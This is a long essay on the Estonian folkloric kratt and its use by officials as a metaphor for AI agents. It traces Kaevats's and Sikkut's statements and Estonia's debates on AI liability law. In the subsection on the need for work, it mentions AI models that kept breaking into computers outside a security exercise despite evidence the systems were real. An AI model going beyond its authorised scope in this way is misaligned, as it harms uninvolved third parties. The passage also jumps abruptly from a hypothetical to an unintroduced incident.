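# Marten Kaevats and the kratt: Estonian folklore as a metaphor for AI agents

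## What is a kratt, and who is Marten Kaevats?

A kratt is a servant in Estonian folklore. Its master builds its body from hay or old household tools, brings it to life through a bargain with the Devil, and sends it out to fetch goods, usually by stealing them. The kratt does whatever its master orders, but it must always have work and turns on a master who leaves it with none. In 2017 and 2018, Marten Kaevats, digital adviser in the Government Office, which supports Estonia's prime minister and cabinet, led a public debate on how the law should treat artificial intelligence (AI). People taking part called AI systems kratts, and the state later adopted "kratt" as its official word for an AI application.

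That description of the kratt is condensed. The archival material that folklorists work from is larger and messier, and the danger of leaving a kratt idle, which now seems the whole point of the creature, takes up less of it than one would expect.

### The kratt in collected folklore

"Kratt" is one of about thirty Estonian terms for the same being, according to Kõiva and Boganeva (2022), in *The Treasure-bearer in East Slavic and Finno-Ugric Contexts*. Two of the most common are puuk, which also means a tick, and pisuhänd, or "spark tail", after the trail of fire by which people recognised it in the night sky. The word "kratt" is probably a loan from Scandinavian "skratt", according to Mihkelev (2019), in *Folk Tradition and Multimedia in Contemporary Estonian Culture*. Under every name, the creature steals grain, milk, beer or money from other people and carries it home, so folklorists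 class it as a "treasure-bearer". Inland storytellers also had a kratt that brought fish, but it did not catch on along the coast or on the islands, where people fished every day.

Some kratts were objects that people built, and others were animals, such as toads, black cats or crows. Still others were people whose souls flew out to steal while their bodies lay breathless on the ground. Estonians later compared AI with the built kratt, the only kind that resembled a machine.

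Building a kratt took three consecutive Thursday nights in one month, at a place where three roads met. Kõiva and Boganeva list the parts: worn-out cloth, pea stalks (hay in modern retellings), rope, the halves of an old wooden bowl for buttocks, bits of iron for teeth, and a glowing coal for the heart. The maker then spoke a charm, and more than fifty of these survive. In one from Martna, recorded in 1937, he offers the kratt bread, milk, and no heavy loads of gold or silver. Often he also had to give three drops of blood, and sometimes the Devil came to the crossroads in person. The blood sealed a contract for the maker's soul, so in many versions he cheats and draws it from a cat's paw or a piglet.

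A farmer who did not want to build a kratt could buy one. In a standard Estonian tale, a farmer buys a kratt at the fair in Riga, but on the way home he sees only a heap of junk on his sleigh and throws it out. The next time he travels that road, he finds grain and other valuables piled up at the spot, because the junk was a kratt and had kept working.

In *The Treasure-Bringer*, a nineteenth-century literary version, Jannsen tells the story at length and makes it much darker. A ruined farmer learns the method from Michel, a wandering beggar reputed to be a wizard. He needs a broomstick for the body, a broken jug for the head, a piece of glass for the nose and, for the arms, two yarn reels that a hundred-year-old woman has used. On the third Thursday he lets his blood fall on the figure. It rolls its eyes, turns round and asks what he wants. The farmer runs away, and the creature chases him,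 demanding to know why he brought it to life if he meant to desert it. It tells him that by running he has broken the compact. He has sold his soul for nothing and freed the creature to torment him until he dies.

### Keeping a kratt and getting rid of it

According to Kõiva and Boganeva, the master of a living kratt had to give it work or food without a break. Storytellers seem to have been more interested in the food. In the most common Estonian tale, which exists in hundreds of records, the household puts out porridge with butter for the kratt, and a servant eats the porridge and defecates in the bowl. The kratt attacks because its meal was spoiled, not because it has run out of work. In a version from Torma, which dates from 1930, the farm servant has been getting worse food than the kratt. Two kratts come to dinner, argue in baby talk about whether the porridge is any good, and then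 set the house on fire.

The restless worker is still genuine folklore. In *The folk and others*, Valk (2014) lists among the most frequent motifs a kratt that works for its owner without rest, and an owner who can get rid of it and save his soul only by giving it an impossible task. These motifs are already very close to the modern rule about idleness.

In modern retellings, the impossible task is usually to build a ladder out of bread. The kratt works at it for so long that its hay body catches fire and burns to pieces. People also believed that a bright meteor was a kratt that had become enraged by such a task and burst into flames. In *Kratid*, a popular retelling in Eesti Elu for Estonians in Canada, Vincent Teetsov writes that the master chose hay so that the kratt would be easier to dispose of.

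The trick could fail. In Jannsen's tale, Michel knew a peasant who ordered his kratt to fill a barrel with water using a sieve. The kratt did not rest until the drops hanging from the sieve had filled the barrel, and the peasant died still owning it. The ruined farmer in the same tale locks his kratt in his house and sets fire to the thatch, but when it rises unhurt from the ruins, he dies of terror. Most of these endings involve fire. In the legends Valk surveys, an angry kratt burns down its master's house, but in the account most often repeated now, the kratt burns and the master escapes.

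### Whose grain was it?

Valk connects the popularity of these legends with Estonian village life in the later nineteenth century, when peasants had begun to buy their own farms and some prospered. Farmhands, maids and others who had failed to become farmers explained a neighbour's success as the result of a contract with the Devil. In a legend from Kodavere, recorded in 1889, two farmers have fields of equal size and work equally hard, yet one is rich and the other poor. The poor farmer mixes dried spruce needles into his grain. After a whirlwind passes over the heap, he visits his neighbour and finds him winnowing grain with spruce needles in it. The poor farmer threatens to bring in a wizard, the thefts stop, and he becomes as rich as his neighbour.

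The folklorist Taive Särg, in folklore.ee's *Homestead*, sees behind such stories a belief among country people that wealth could not be created or destroyed, only moved, so a farm that gained a lot must have taken it from somewhere. Särg also thinks the tales worked as a form of social control, since people suspected anyone who had accumulated much more than others in similar circumstances, and perhaps shared less, of owning a kratt. The neighbours told these legends, and in them the kratt was chiefly a thief that made its master rich at their expense. This matters for the later comparison with AI because a modern reader easily pictures the kratt as a labour-saving device, and Teetsov does have it reaping and threshing.

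An editor's note to Jannsen's tale suggests that the kratt began as a house spirit that did nothing worse than rob the neighbours for its patrons, and became diabolical only after Christianity arrived. Särg writes more generally in *Estonian folk belief. Notes* that, under Christian influence, people came to liken the old protective spirits to devils and ghosts.

### "Rehepapp" and "November"

Much of what Estonians now picture when they hear the word "kratt" comes from fiction. Eduard Tubin's ballet *Kratt* premiered in 1943. The Estonian National Opera staged it again in 2015, two years before the debate on AI law, and set it in a modern factory. Mihkelev quotes the production's costume designer, Gerly Tinn, who said that having a goblin work for you means "you need to be a good master: this is a serious responsibility". Tinn's goblin came out of a machine, "maybe from the world of computers".

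The most influential work is Andrus Kivirähk's comic novel *Rehepapp ehk November* ("Old Barny, or November"), published in 2000. It follows a village under Baltic German landlords through a single month. Nearly everybody steals, from the manor, from one another and from hell. Villagers routinely keep kratts, and they cheat the Devil by giving him currant juice instead of blood. The book was a best-seller, phrases from it entered everyday speech, and its characters later appeared in television advertisements urging people to vote on the European Union.

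Heinapuu and Kikas (2004), in *Folk Belief or Anecdote*, warn against reading Kivirähk's novel as a guide to what Estonians once believed. They group it with folk humour rather than folk religion. In the old legends, people usually lose when they meet the supernatural, while in Kivirähk's village the cleverer side wins, and the Devil is rarely on that side. This seems right about the tone, though Kivirähk did not invent the trickery. The tricks with cat's blood and piglet's blood were already in the archives, but he made an occasional trick part of everyday life.

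One of Kivirähk's kratts is made of snow instead of the usual rusty pails, old brooms or beehives. Hans, a lovesick taskmaster, builds it hoping it will bring him the baron's daughter, but he learns that kratts cannot carry people and that this one cannot even come indoors. It can only tell him sad romantic stories until it melts. Hans gives his own soul in exchange for the kratt's, and the Devil kills him. Heinapuu and Kikas suspect that Kivirähk took the idea of a snow kratt from a folktale about an old couple who model a child out of snow.

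Rainer Sarnet's film *November*, adapted from the novel, opened in Estonia in February 2017. It begins with a kratt stealing a cow and carrying it through the air to its master's farm. Mihkelev notes that Sarnet built the kratts from unusual twenty-first-century materials, so they do not seem to belong to the nineteenth century. Estonian audiences therefore had a fresh image of the kratt as a walking contraption that winter, while their government was preparing to let driverless cars onto the roads.

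### Marten Kaevats

Kaevats trained as an architect and city planner before moving into technology policy. According to the PINC conference, in *Marten Kaevats*, he was a founding member of the New World Society, a civic group that pressed for more participatory democracy from 2007, and he helped to found a free web platform called Community Tools in 2008. He told GovInsider, in *Estonia's vision for an 'invisible government'*, that he "ended up in digital policy" because planning a city means thinking about complex systems.

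Self-driving vehicles connected Kaevats's work in architecture with his later work in government. In 2015 he headed the curatorial team of the Tallinn Architecture Biennale, on the theme "Self-Driven City". According to PINC, he began working to prepare society for self-driving transport that same year. In January 2019 he told Whitehouse (2019, *Enabling e-government*) that three and a half years earlier he could not have imagined working in the civil service, let alone enjoying it.

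Kaevats finished a government talent management programme in 2017. That summer, Estonia launched driverless buses to mark its presidency of the Council of the European Union, and O-mag quoted him at the launch as adviser for digital innovation in the Government Office's strategy unit. By the time of Whitehouse's interview, his title was National Digital Advisor. *Marten Kaevats*, an undated biography from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, gives the same title and describes him as the country's unofficial chief innovation officer. He had left the post by 2023, when the e-Governance Conference's biography, also titled *Marten Kaevats*, introduced him as the former adviser, an independent consultant and a co-founder of GovStack, an international project that builds reusable open-source software for governments. It also credited him with initiating Estonia's AI policy.

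Much of Kaevats's work as an adviser concerned what he called "invisible" government. He argued to Whitehouse that citizens should receive what they are entitled to from the state without having to apply. For example, within minutes of a birth, the parents would get an email listing their benefits and offering a choice of kindergartens, because algorithms would already have gathered the necessary information.

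### From driverless cars to AI agents

In November 2016 Estonia's Government Office set up an expert group on self-driving vehicles under Pirko Konsa. On 2 March 2017 the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications announced in *Estonia Allowing a Number of Self-Driving Cars on the Streets Starting Today* (2017) that companies could test such cars on public roads, provided that a driver was in the car and able to take control if necessary.

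That condition postponed the hard question of who is responsible when a driverless car has an accident. When a driver sits in the car, the law can start with that person. Without a driver, the candidates are the owner, the manufacturer and whoever wrote the software, none of whom was steering. The passenger may only have named a destination.

A driverless car is one example of an AI agent, which is an AI system that takes actions on someone's behalf. A program that only answers questions might recommend winter tyres, while an agent could choose the tyres, pay for them with its owner's money and book the garage. The owner can ignore a bad recommendation, but after a bad purchase the money has gone, and the owner, the shop and the agent's developer may disagree about who agreed to what. The same problem arises with driverless cars, and would arise with software that trades shares or decides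 benefit claims. Officials writing rules for driverless cars would therefore have to cover many other agents too, or explain why cars needed their own law. According to PINC, Kaevats similarly thought that self-driving cars had prompted the search for a legal framework but that its scope was much bigger. The bill that officials began to discuss soon became popularly known as the kratt law.

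## What did Kaevats use the kratt to say about control and purpose?

Kaevats did not use the idle kratt as a warning about AI in his government statement of March 2018, or in interviews he gave in autumn 2017 and January 2019. He spoke there about software whose own makers cannot explain its decisions, and about the need to write rules for it anyway. Siim Sikkut, a colleague at the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications, wrote an official warning about kratts left to themselves, which appeared in 2019.

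### Kaevats on AI, 2017 to 2019

*A Maslow-Inspired Hierarchy of Engagement with AI Model* (2025) dates the proposal for a kratt law to 2017. A first full draft came out in Estonian on 16 October, and Kaevats discussed it soon afterwards in Emerging Europe's *Estonia Proposes Bill of Rights and Responsibilities for Robots*. He said that driverless cars were "just robots on wheels" and that the existing traffic rules were not enough for them. The law would also cover self-regulating refrigerators, smart teddy bears and broker bots. Kaevats wanted every AI to have "representative rights", so that it could buy and sell on its owner's behalf. The purpose of its actions would therefore come from the owner. In the remarks quoted in the article, he does not discuss what an AI might do without orders, or with orders that its owner had not thought through.

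Kaevats said more about control on 27 March 2018, when the Government Office announced an expert group to prepare a bill and a strategy for kratts, by which it then meant fully autonomous information systems. In the announcement, *Estonia will have an artificial intelligence strategy* (2018), he said that most AI applications in use were not very complex but that this would change within a few years. He explained that the legal difficulty was that AI worked like a "black box", so sometimes not even the people who had built a system knew how it had reached a decision. He added that its algorithms lacked the "classical cause-and-effect relations" of existing software.

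Taken literally, that last remark goes too far. A trained model is still a computer program, and its output follows from its input and the numbers stored in it during training. But it contains no reason that a person could read. When ordinary software rejects a benefit claim, it applies a rule that somebody wrote, such as an income limit, and a programmer can find the line of code. In a trained model, the rejection may come from millions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand.

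Kaevats's remedy was to keep improving the algorithms until they did as well as a human or better at a given decision point. This tests their results, so nobody needs to examine how they work. For instance, one could compare how often driverless cars and human drivers crash at the same junctions. But somebody still has to choose the decision point and define what counts as doing well, and a good average can hide failures that no human driver would make. A system could also pass the test at a job that nobody should have given it. Kaevats called it an unresolved question who is responsible for the results of decisions made without human interference, so he did not present the test as a complete answer.

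A magical servant is in some ways a natural picture for such a black box. Viidalepp (2023), in *The Expected AI as a Sociocultural Construct*, a dissertation on how folklore, myth and science fiction shape what people expect of AI, quotes the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, who wrote in 1956 that when an observer cannot see some of a system's variables, the rest of it "may develop remarkable, even miraculous, properties". Viidalepp finds the same effect in ancient Greek temples, where hidden mechanisms moved doors and statues so that worshippers would feel the presence of a god. The worshippers were awed even though they knew that people had built these devices. The maker of a kratt was in a similar position. He had chosen every stick and rag in its body, but its life came from the Devil, and he did not have to understand it. The comparison does not fit Kaevats's remedy, because engineers can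 test a black box on thousands of cases, record the results and change the system, while the farmer had to accept the kratt as it was.

Invest in Estonia's *AI and the Kratt momentum*, written shortly before the Tallinn Digital Summit of October 2018, explains in a footnote that the government uses the kratt "as a metaphor for AI and its complexities". The footnote briefly describes the kratt but doesn't mention idleness. Invest in Estonia published the article without a byline, so there is no good reason to attribute the explanation to Kaevats.

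The article does raise two questions about control: how anyone can vouch for the decisions of algorithms that keep changing, and how anyone can be sure that nobody has tampered with the sensor data they use. Estonia protects medical records with blockchain, a kind of record that is hard to alter unnoticed, and the writer suggests that this may help. It might help with the data, but a car whose sensors report a pedestrian accurately can still respond wrongly.

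In January 2019, Kaevats told Whitehouse that regulating AI was extremely difficult because its capabilities were constantly changing. He thought the state would eventually have to create a legal framework. As an example of what could happen without clear rules, he pointed to the Chinese state's use of facial recognition to police people's behaviour. There, the technology does what its master wants and harms other people. The kratt of the village legends, which robbed the neighbours on its master's orders, fits this worry better than the idle kratt does, although Kaevats did not draw the parallel.

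He was more hopeful about what AI could do for Estonia. "AI is the next step for e-governance", he says on his PINC speaker page. But he does not mention there how the "invisible" government he hoped for would affect control. People who never apply for a benefit may not notice when an algorithm has wrongly passed them over, so the state has to do almost all the checking.

In these remarks, Kaevats does not mention the idle kratt or even use the word "kratt". In the March 2018 announcement, the word appears in the Government Office's text, outside his quotations. He may well have told the story elsewhere, perhaps at a conference. World Government Summit's *Future of e-Estonia* lists him as a speaker at a session on Estonia's plans for AI, but the session summary does not mention kratts. It is also unclear whether he chose the word. Estonia's AI Taskforce (2019), the expert group that grew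 out of the announcement, credits the term to the project's "initiators" without naming them.

### Sikkut's unattended kratts

Sikkut chaired the taskforce and signed the foreword to its May 2019 report. He wrote that Estonia had to use AI, a powerful tool, responsibly and safely, "so that the kratts won't harm us if left unattended", as kratts did in folklore. He also gave public caution as the reason officials had started to call AI applications kratts. A third of Estonians believed that modern kratts could bring the country many benefits, while 67% expected the authorities to be rather careful with the technology.

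This kratt differs slightly from the one in the legends. Folk kratts attacked when their masters left them without work or served them spoiled porridge, and seldom because nobody was watching them. The kratt that the farmer threw off his sleigh on the way home from Riga had nobody watching it, and it piled up grain for him at the roadside. A reader of an AI report will probably take "unattended" to mean that nobody is supervising the system, though the word can also cover a master's failure to provide work or food. The warning about supervision is the more useful one for a government department.

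While Estonia was working on the law, Sikkut wanted to clear away myths and stereotypes early on, such as the idea that "robots are taking over everything", according to IBTimes UK's *Estonia working on legislation to give robots and AI legal status*. By May 2019 he was introducing AI through the kratt, a creature that can burn down its master's house. This image fits his earlier aim better than it first appears, because a kratt endangers one household without trying to take over the rest of the world, and in most modern retellings a sensible master gets the better of it.

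Other writers draw the moral differently. In Eesti Elu, Maarika Merirand describes two dangers: a kratt did exactly what its master told it and nothing else, and it turned against him if it became idle. Teetsov, writing about the film *November*, also in Eesti Elu, finds the kratts so grisly that one would want to keep them working indefinitely so that "they leave you alone". *The Legal Systems Selected for Comparison*, a legal study that covers Estonia, describes the kratt as a creature that could help people but "still had to be watched".

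These retellings conflate three largely unrelated dangers. A servant with no task is dangerous only if it has some need to work. A badly worded task is dangerous because the servant may follow the words and miss the intention. An unsupervised task is dangerous, even if the order was good, because no one notices when the work goes wrong. The remedies also conflict. Giving an idle kratt more work may calm it, but it also gives the master more orders to get wrong and more work to check.

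### How far does an AI system resemble a kratt?

Kaevats did not go through the legend part by part in these statements. Comparing each part with the AI agents of 2026 is a way to test the metaphor, but the results can't be attributed to him.

The comparison between the kratt and AI seems natural because of the kratt's body. Somebody builds a servant out of ordinary objects, none of which can do much alone. An AI system likewise consists of computers, data and program code, and its abilities are hard to guess from a list of the parts. The legend is misleading about the maker, though. One farmer builds the kratt, gives it orders and suffers if it goes wrong. Hundreds or thousands of people may work for years on a system like ChatGPT, as Viidalepp points out, and public discussion then treats the result as a single being that acts by itself. Most owners of an AI agent had no part in making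 it. They are closer to the farmer who bought a kratt at the fair and could not tell what he had on his sleigh. They can decide what to ask of the agent, but usually have no say in how its developer trained it.

#### Doing exactly as told

Literal obedience fits conventional software better than it fits AI. According to Estonia's AI Taskforce, traditional programs carry out their developer's orders, while AI has no "strictly prescribed programme logic" and must find the right solution by machine learning. A kratt in the policy sense is therefore software that does not simply follow the steps its maker laid down. Kaevats made the same point with his black box, since a perfectly literal servant would be predictable.

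Still, AI systems can follow goals as literally as the kratt followed orders. Developers of a learning system do not specify each step, but they choose what to reward, and owners of an agent choose what to ask for. Either can leave out something that seemed too obvious to mention. Suppose an owner tells an agent to find the cheapest winter tyres, and it orders a set that does not fit the car. The agent worked out for itself where to look and how to pay, but it still followed the instruction too literally.

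The peasant who told his kratt to fill a barrel with a sieve made this kind of mistake. He wanted the kratt to fail, but he had asked for a full barrel, and he got one. This is probably the most useful kratt story for understanding AI, because the kratt carried out the order by a method the peasant had not considered.

#### The need for work

The rule about idleness, by contrast, has almost no counterpart in software, which has no known urge to work. A chatbot does nothing until it receives a message. An agent might keep running after its work has stopped being useful, for example by renewing a monthly subscription that its owner no longer uses. But that agent still has a task, and the fault is that nobody told it when to stop. The Estonian state did have a reason to keep finding work for kratts, because its digital agenda set a target of 50 in use by 2021.

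An agent with plenty to do can still cause harm. For example, a company might test its defences by having an agent break into a practice copy of its network, and tell the agent that every computer it can reach is part of the exercise. If somebody has connected the practice network to the internet by mistake, the agent could break into another firm's computers.

These models already had plenty to do, so a master who had learned from the legend to keep his servant busy would have been no safer. Another task of the same kind would have given them another chance to do damage. The false statement about the simulation in their instructions was partly to blame, and a more careful check of the network might have prevented the break-ins. Neither point fully explains what happened, because the models also had evidence that the systems were real and carried on.

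#### The duty to watch

Supervision is the strongest part of the comparison, though it owes more to Sikkut and later writers than to the old legends. When Estonia's AI Taskforce reported, the public sector had 16 AI solutions in use or in testing, including ones that detected whether farmers had mown their meadows and predicted where highway patrols would be needed. According to the taskforce, none of the kratts in use made decisions independently. They helped officials decide, so their output had no effect until a person acted on it.

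An agent that acts for its owner removes the owner from the action, or at least moves them further from it. In June 2026 Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed a plan to give AI agents digital identities, according to the Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026). Agents would act for people, companies or organisations within "clearly defined limits", and in a way that others could verify and audit. This is close to a modern version of the master's duty to watch the kratt, although a spending limit can stop a bad purchase, while an audit may only show afterwards which agent made it.

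Kaevats's black box makes supervision harder. A farmer could look into his barn and see whose grain the kratt had brought. An official supervising an AI system can see that it has flagged a meadow as unmown but may not be able to find out why, so the official must either inspect the meadow or trust the system's record. Once the system has been right often enough, the official may stop checking, which would leave the kratt unattended in Sikkut's sense even though somebody is still officially in charge of it.

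#### The ladder made of bread

The impossible task is the oddest part of the legend to apply to AI, because an owner does not normally need a trick to get rid of an AI system. The owner can stop the program, cancel the account or withdraw the agent's access to a bank card, provided they know the agent is running and have the means to stop it. Stopping the agent will not undo a purchase that has already gone through.

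Giving an AI agent an impossible task would be a poor substitute for the off switch, because the agent will not catch fire as a kratt does. It may report that the task is impossible, or keep trying and run up a bill. It may also finish the job in a way its owner never meant to allow, as the kratt with the sieve did.

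## Who is responsible for what a kratt does?

In the legend from Kodavere, the poor farmer whose grain kept vanishing threatened the neighbour who owned the kratt and kept what it brought home, rather than the kratt itself.

In the debate over the kratt law, this bond between master and servant became a legal question about whose act it is when software buys or breaks something. Estonian law distinguishes persons, who can make contracts and owe money, from things, which cannot. A driverless car or a shopping agent was plainly a thing, but its owner wanted it to do some of what only a person could do.

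### Representative rights and the robot-agent

Parliament had already dealt with an easier case. In June 2017 it voted 86 to 0 to allow small delivery robots onto the streets without anyone walking beside them. According to NJORD Law Firm, the "driver" of such a robot is the person or company that possesses it and uses it in traffic. Bloomberg's *Skype's Homeland Grapples With Dilemma of Robot as Legal Person* (2017) reports that the user must also have liability insurance and put contact details on the robot, so an injured pedestrian knows whom to contact. But these robots only carry parcels that somebody else has ordered, and the rule does not cover machines that place orders themselves.

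In October 2017, Kaevats proposed a law giving AIs "representative rights". He told Emerging Europe that an AI could trade on its owner's behalf "with all the relevant duties and responsibilities", but did not say who would bear them. Emerging Europe interpreted the draft as giving "human" liabilities to the bots themselves, but ordinary agency is the more natural reading. When a shop assistant sells a pair of shoes, the contract is between the customer and the shop, and the assistant owes nothing under it. On this reading, the owner of an AI with representative rights would likewise owe any money due under the contracts the AI made.

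Sikkut went further, telling Bloomberg that he saw advantages in giving AI the same legal standing as people and companies. His ministry was considering a new status, the "robot-agent", somewhere between a separate legal person and someone's property. He hoped to have rules in place "within a couple of years", but the ministry first had to find enough political support.

### Four options

What Kaevats called the first full draft of the law was probably a report prepared for the Government Office and dated 15 October 2017. It was closer to a menu than to a bill. Pihlakas (2018), in *Vastutuse omistamise tehnoloogiate teemaga seonduvad väljavõtted “kratiseaduse” raportist*, published excerpts that set out four options:

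- An owner could enter an intelligent robot in a register, which would make it a robot-agent with a limited capacity to hold rights or make contracts. Courts would apply the rules for things or the rules for persons, depending on the case. An unregistered robot would remain a thing.
- Every robot would remain a thing, much as an animal does in Estonian law, but its owner could validly agree to a deal through it.
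- Robots would have no power to make deals. A separate robotics act would define them and set out the rights, duties and liability of their manufacturers and keepers.
- Parliament would change only the laws on motor vehicles.

None of the four made the robot a person. The report called personhood neither necessary nor sensible, now or in the foreseeable future, because even a very intelligent robot carries out a task its manufacturer or keeper has set. It also offered no way to hold a robot itself liable for damage.

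The report based its rules for robot-agents on those for people who cannot legally make every contract alone. The keeper might act as a guardian for any deal not on a permitted list. He might approve a deal beforehand or, failing that, afterwards. Or he might follow the "pocket-money rule", under which a parent gives a child a sum to spend on anything. In each case a public register would show the limits in real time, so sellers could check them.

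Treating robots as things was awkward because a "thing" in Estonian law is a physical object, and much of the software in question has no body. The report worked around this by counting a server as the body of a trading bot, and a microphone and loudspeaker as the body of Apple's Siri.

### An agent orders €5,000 of coffee

Suppose the owner of a café tells an AI agent to reorder coffee for the month. The usual order costs €500, but the agent orders €5,000 worth, and by the time anyone notices, the supplier has roasted the beans. The café is a business, so it cannot count on the consumer's right to return goods bought online. Who pays depends on how the law classifies the agent.

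If the agent is a tool, its order is the owner's. The café owes €5,000, just as it would if the owner had typed an extra zero, unless the general rules on mistakes in contracts let it cancel. The roaster does not need to know that an agent was involved.

If the agent is a representative, responsibility for the purchase depends on its authority. The purchase binds the café if the agent's limit is €10,000, even if buying the beans was foolish. If the limit is €1,000, the October report's rules would make the deal void unless the owner approved it afterwards, and an owner with no use for the beans would refuse. The roaster would then bear the loss because it failed to check the register. A human representative who overstepped would usually have to compensate the roaster, but a robot-agent has no money to do so.

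If an agent were a legal person with its own funds, it would be the one that owed the roaster for the coffee. If it held only €2,000 of the €5,000 owed, the roaster would lose the other €3,000, while the café would lose only what it had put into the agent. Owners would then have a reason to keep little money in their agents. The law could require each agent to hold enough money or insurance, but the café would still provide the money, only earlier. The report also mentions proposals for a compensation fund, which would spread the loss among those who paid into it.

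If the agent were treated as a defective product, the café would still owe the roaster and would have to recover the money from the developer afterwards. The product liability rule that Pihlakas excerpts covers death, bodily injury and damage to health, so it would not cover an order for too much coffee. The café would have to rely on its contract with the developer, which the developer probably wrote.

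Even where product liability applies, the injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. That is hard when the system is what Kaevats called a "black box". In the coffee case, the developer could also argue that the agent worked properly and the instruction was vague.

### Triniti's objection

The law firm Triniti, which prepared a legal analysis for the ministry, objected that giving robots personal rights and responsibilities "goes against Europe's humanist history of law", Bloomberg reported. Triniti may well have written the October report too, though Pihlakas does not say who wrote it. If Triniti did, the robot-agent was the firm's attempt to let machines make contracts without treating them as persons.

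The law already treats companies as persons, which is an obvious answer to Triniti. Invest in Estonia reported in 2018 that a separate status for algorithms, "similar to companies", was the idea people most wanted to discuss. The October report had already dealt with the comparison by pointing out that a company can act in law only because human beings represent it. An AI with the status of a company would make its decisions without such representatives.

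Sikkut came closest to replying with his remark about getting "myths and stereotypes" out of the way, which Bloomberg printed directly after the objection. The remark does not really answer the objection, because someone can accept that robots are not about to take over and still think that only people, and organisations run by people, should have legal duties. Kaevats told Emerging Europe that the law would in the long term open "a completely new paragraph in legal history", so he seems to have seen the break with tradition as part of its appeal.

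The coffee order suggests a more practical objection to making the agent a legal person. It would let the owner blame the agent for its mistakes without providing any money to pay for them.

### No kratt act

By May 2019, Estonia's AI Taskforce had rejected the idea of a special status for AI agents. It found no need for a single "kratt act" and wrote that making an AI agent a subject of law would create "illusionary legal certainty" without settling who is liable. It also rejected a central register, which it considered an unreasonable attempt to regulate in advance.

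*Kuidas elada koos krattidega?* (Kerikmäe, Minn and Pärgmäe, 2019) explains the legal analysis that Tallinn University of Technology carried out with the law firm Tehver ja Partnerid, on which this decision was based. According to the analysis, kratts were and would remain human tools that directly or indirectly expressed a person's will, even when that person had given them a lot of freedom. Only a "superkratt" with a will independent of any human would need different treatment, and a superkratt was not possible yet or in the near future.

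The taskforce proposed that, between private parties, the law should treat a kratt's acts as those of its user. Kerikmäe and colleagues say only that such a rule deserves consideration. The taskforce also laid down the risk-sharing principle that those who benefit from self-learning software should answer for its errors, "even if the system is unpredictable", so an owner could not avoid responsibility by arguing that its workings are opaque.

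The trouble with this principle is that more than one party benefits. The café gets its coffee ordered, and the developer gets a monthly fee. Where strict liability applies, the taskforce proposed letting the injured party claim from the user first, even if the user had done nothing wrong, and letting the user recover some of the money from the developer or manufacturer. It did not want strict liability for all software, because most programs are not dangerous in the way a car is. It left the matter to the courts for the time being, and named medical applications and service robots as areas where stricter rules might make sense.

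Criminal law needed more work. The October report describes a program, built to protect a computer from malware, that learns to enter a website it classifies as dangerous and destroy suspicious programs there. This damages someone else's property, but it is unclear who has committed the offence. Estonian law already punished people who committed crimes through another person. The taskforce wanted to extend this to crimes committed through a kratt, and to make it an offence to create a kratt that endangers property or the environment.

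The taskforce's rule seems to me sounder than its reason for it.

An AI agent that breaks into the wrong firm's computers during a security test is carrying out a task that a person set, but it is a stretch to say the break-in expresses that person's will. The owner can still be liable. A rule that assigns the agent's acts to its user applies whether or not the user wanted them.

This outcome also fits the folklore better than a robot-agent would. Neighbours blamed the master, who enjoyed the stolen grain and had pledged his soul. The Devil, who gave the kratt life, never compensated anybody. Jannsen's tale comes closest to the other view, because its kratt accuses its maker of breaking their compact, as if it had rights against him. But even that kratt owns nothing, and a neighbour could have recovered his stolen grain only from the farmer.

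The farmer who threw his purchase off the sleigh is a harder case. He owned the kratt and profited from it, but he didn't know it was working and wasn't using it in any ordinary sense. He would be responsible under a rule that covers anyone who benefits from a kratt, but perhaps not under one that covers only users.

Officials kept working on a general law after the taskforce. In August 2020 they were doing so through a statement of intent on regulating the effects of algorithmic systems, *Algoritmiliste süsteemide mõjude reguleerimise väljatöötamise kavatsus („krati VTK“)* (2020). According to *The Legal Systems Selected for Comparison*, the government dropped the idea of a general national law when the European Commission announced its plans for an AI regulation in 2021, and focused on the EU negotiations instead.

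### When the state is the master

A café owner who dislikes the risk can stop using an agent, but people who apply for a benefit cannot choose whether the state uses a kratt to assess them. It therefore matters more that the state cannot deny responsibility for the result. Estonia's AI Taskforce held that a public authority must answer for its kratt and may not excuse itself by blaming the kratt's creator or an error in the data.

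In *A Kratt as an Administrative Body* (2020), Ivo Pilving and Monika Mikiver argue that a decision always formally belongs to the institution that uses the algorithm. They worry that this may become a mere formality, because an institution can be legally responsible for a decision it does not really control. Pilving chaired the Administrative Law Chamber of Estonia's Supreme Court and Mikiver advised the Ministry of Justice, but both were writing in a personal capacity.

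The legal requirements depend on how much the official still does. If a kratt forecasts a factory's emissions and an official then decides on the permit, the ordinary rules are enough. If the official approves the result without reviewing it, or is no longer involved, parliament may have to approve the arrangement. Tax law already allows fully automated decisions, and its precise definitions suit them fairly well.

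Decisions that call for judgement are harder to automate. Pilving and Mikiver give the example of an order to close a fish-processing plant infected with a dangerous bacterium. One can write the choice as a ratio of consumers' health to the freedom to do business, and close the plant if the result is greater than one. But the formula does not specify how much weight each side should get for this particular plant, and such cases are too unusual to supply enough training data. Pilving and Mikiver compare rash use of machine learning in government to exercising public authority "in line with a horoscope".

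Pilving is blunter in his slides *Kratid võimu juures*, writing "Krati isikustamine on lubamatu" ("personifying a kratt is impermissible") under a heading about giving authorities no leniency. He adds that product liability does not suit the public sector, so an authority cannot send an injured citizen to the software company. He wants a law on the state's own kratts that would require a minister or someone higher to authorise their use, and a basis in statute wherever they seriously interfere with people's rights. His proposal is much narrower than the kratt law of 2017, and it places duties on those who use kratts without giving the kratts legal status.

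### The law in 2026

Estonia still has no general AI law of its own. As of March 2026, the EU's AI Act governed the field, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Estonia* (2026). The Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Depending on how dangerous a use of AI is, the Act may ban it or impose duties such as risk assessment and human oversight. These duties may prevent some mistakes, but ordinary contract law still determines whether the café or the roaster pays for the coffee.

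Rules for the state's kratts have also taken longer than planned. When Pilving and Mikiver wrote their article, the government intended to send parliament a bill on automated administrative decisions by June 2020. In February 2026 the University of Tartu's law faculty was still commenting on a draft. Its opinion, *Arvamus eelnõule “Haldusmenetluse seaduse ja avaliku teabe seaduse muutmise seadus* (2026), complained that the ministry had paid too little attention to the draft's effects on fundamental rights.

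The June 2026 plan to give AI agents digital identities has revived part of the 2017 debate. The Star's headline, *Estonia to grant AI bots legal rights with personal ID numbers* (2026), suggests a return to robot personhood. Prime Minister Michal's explanation is closer to Kaevats's idea of representative rights. He said it must be clear on whose behalf an agent is acting and "who is ultimately responsible", according to bne IntelliNews' *Estonia plans world's first digital identities for AI agents* (2026).

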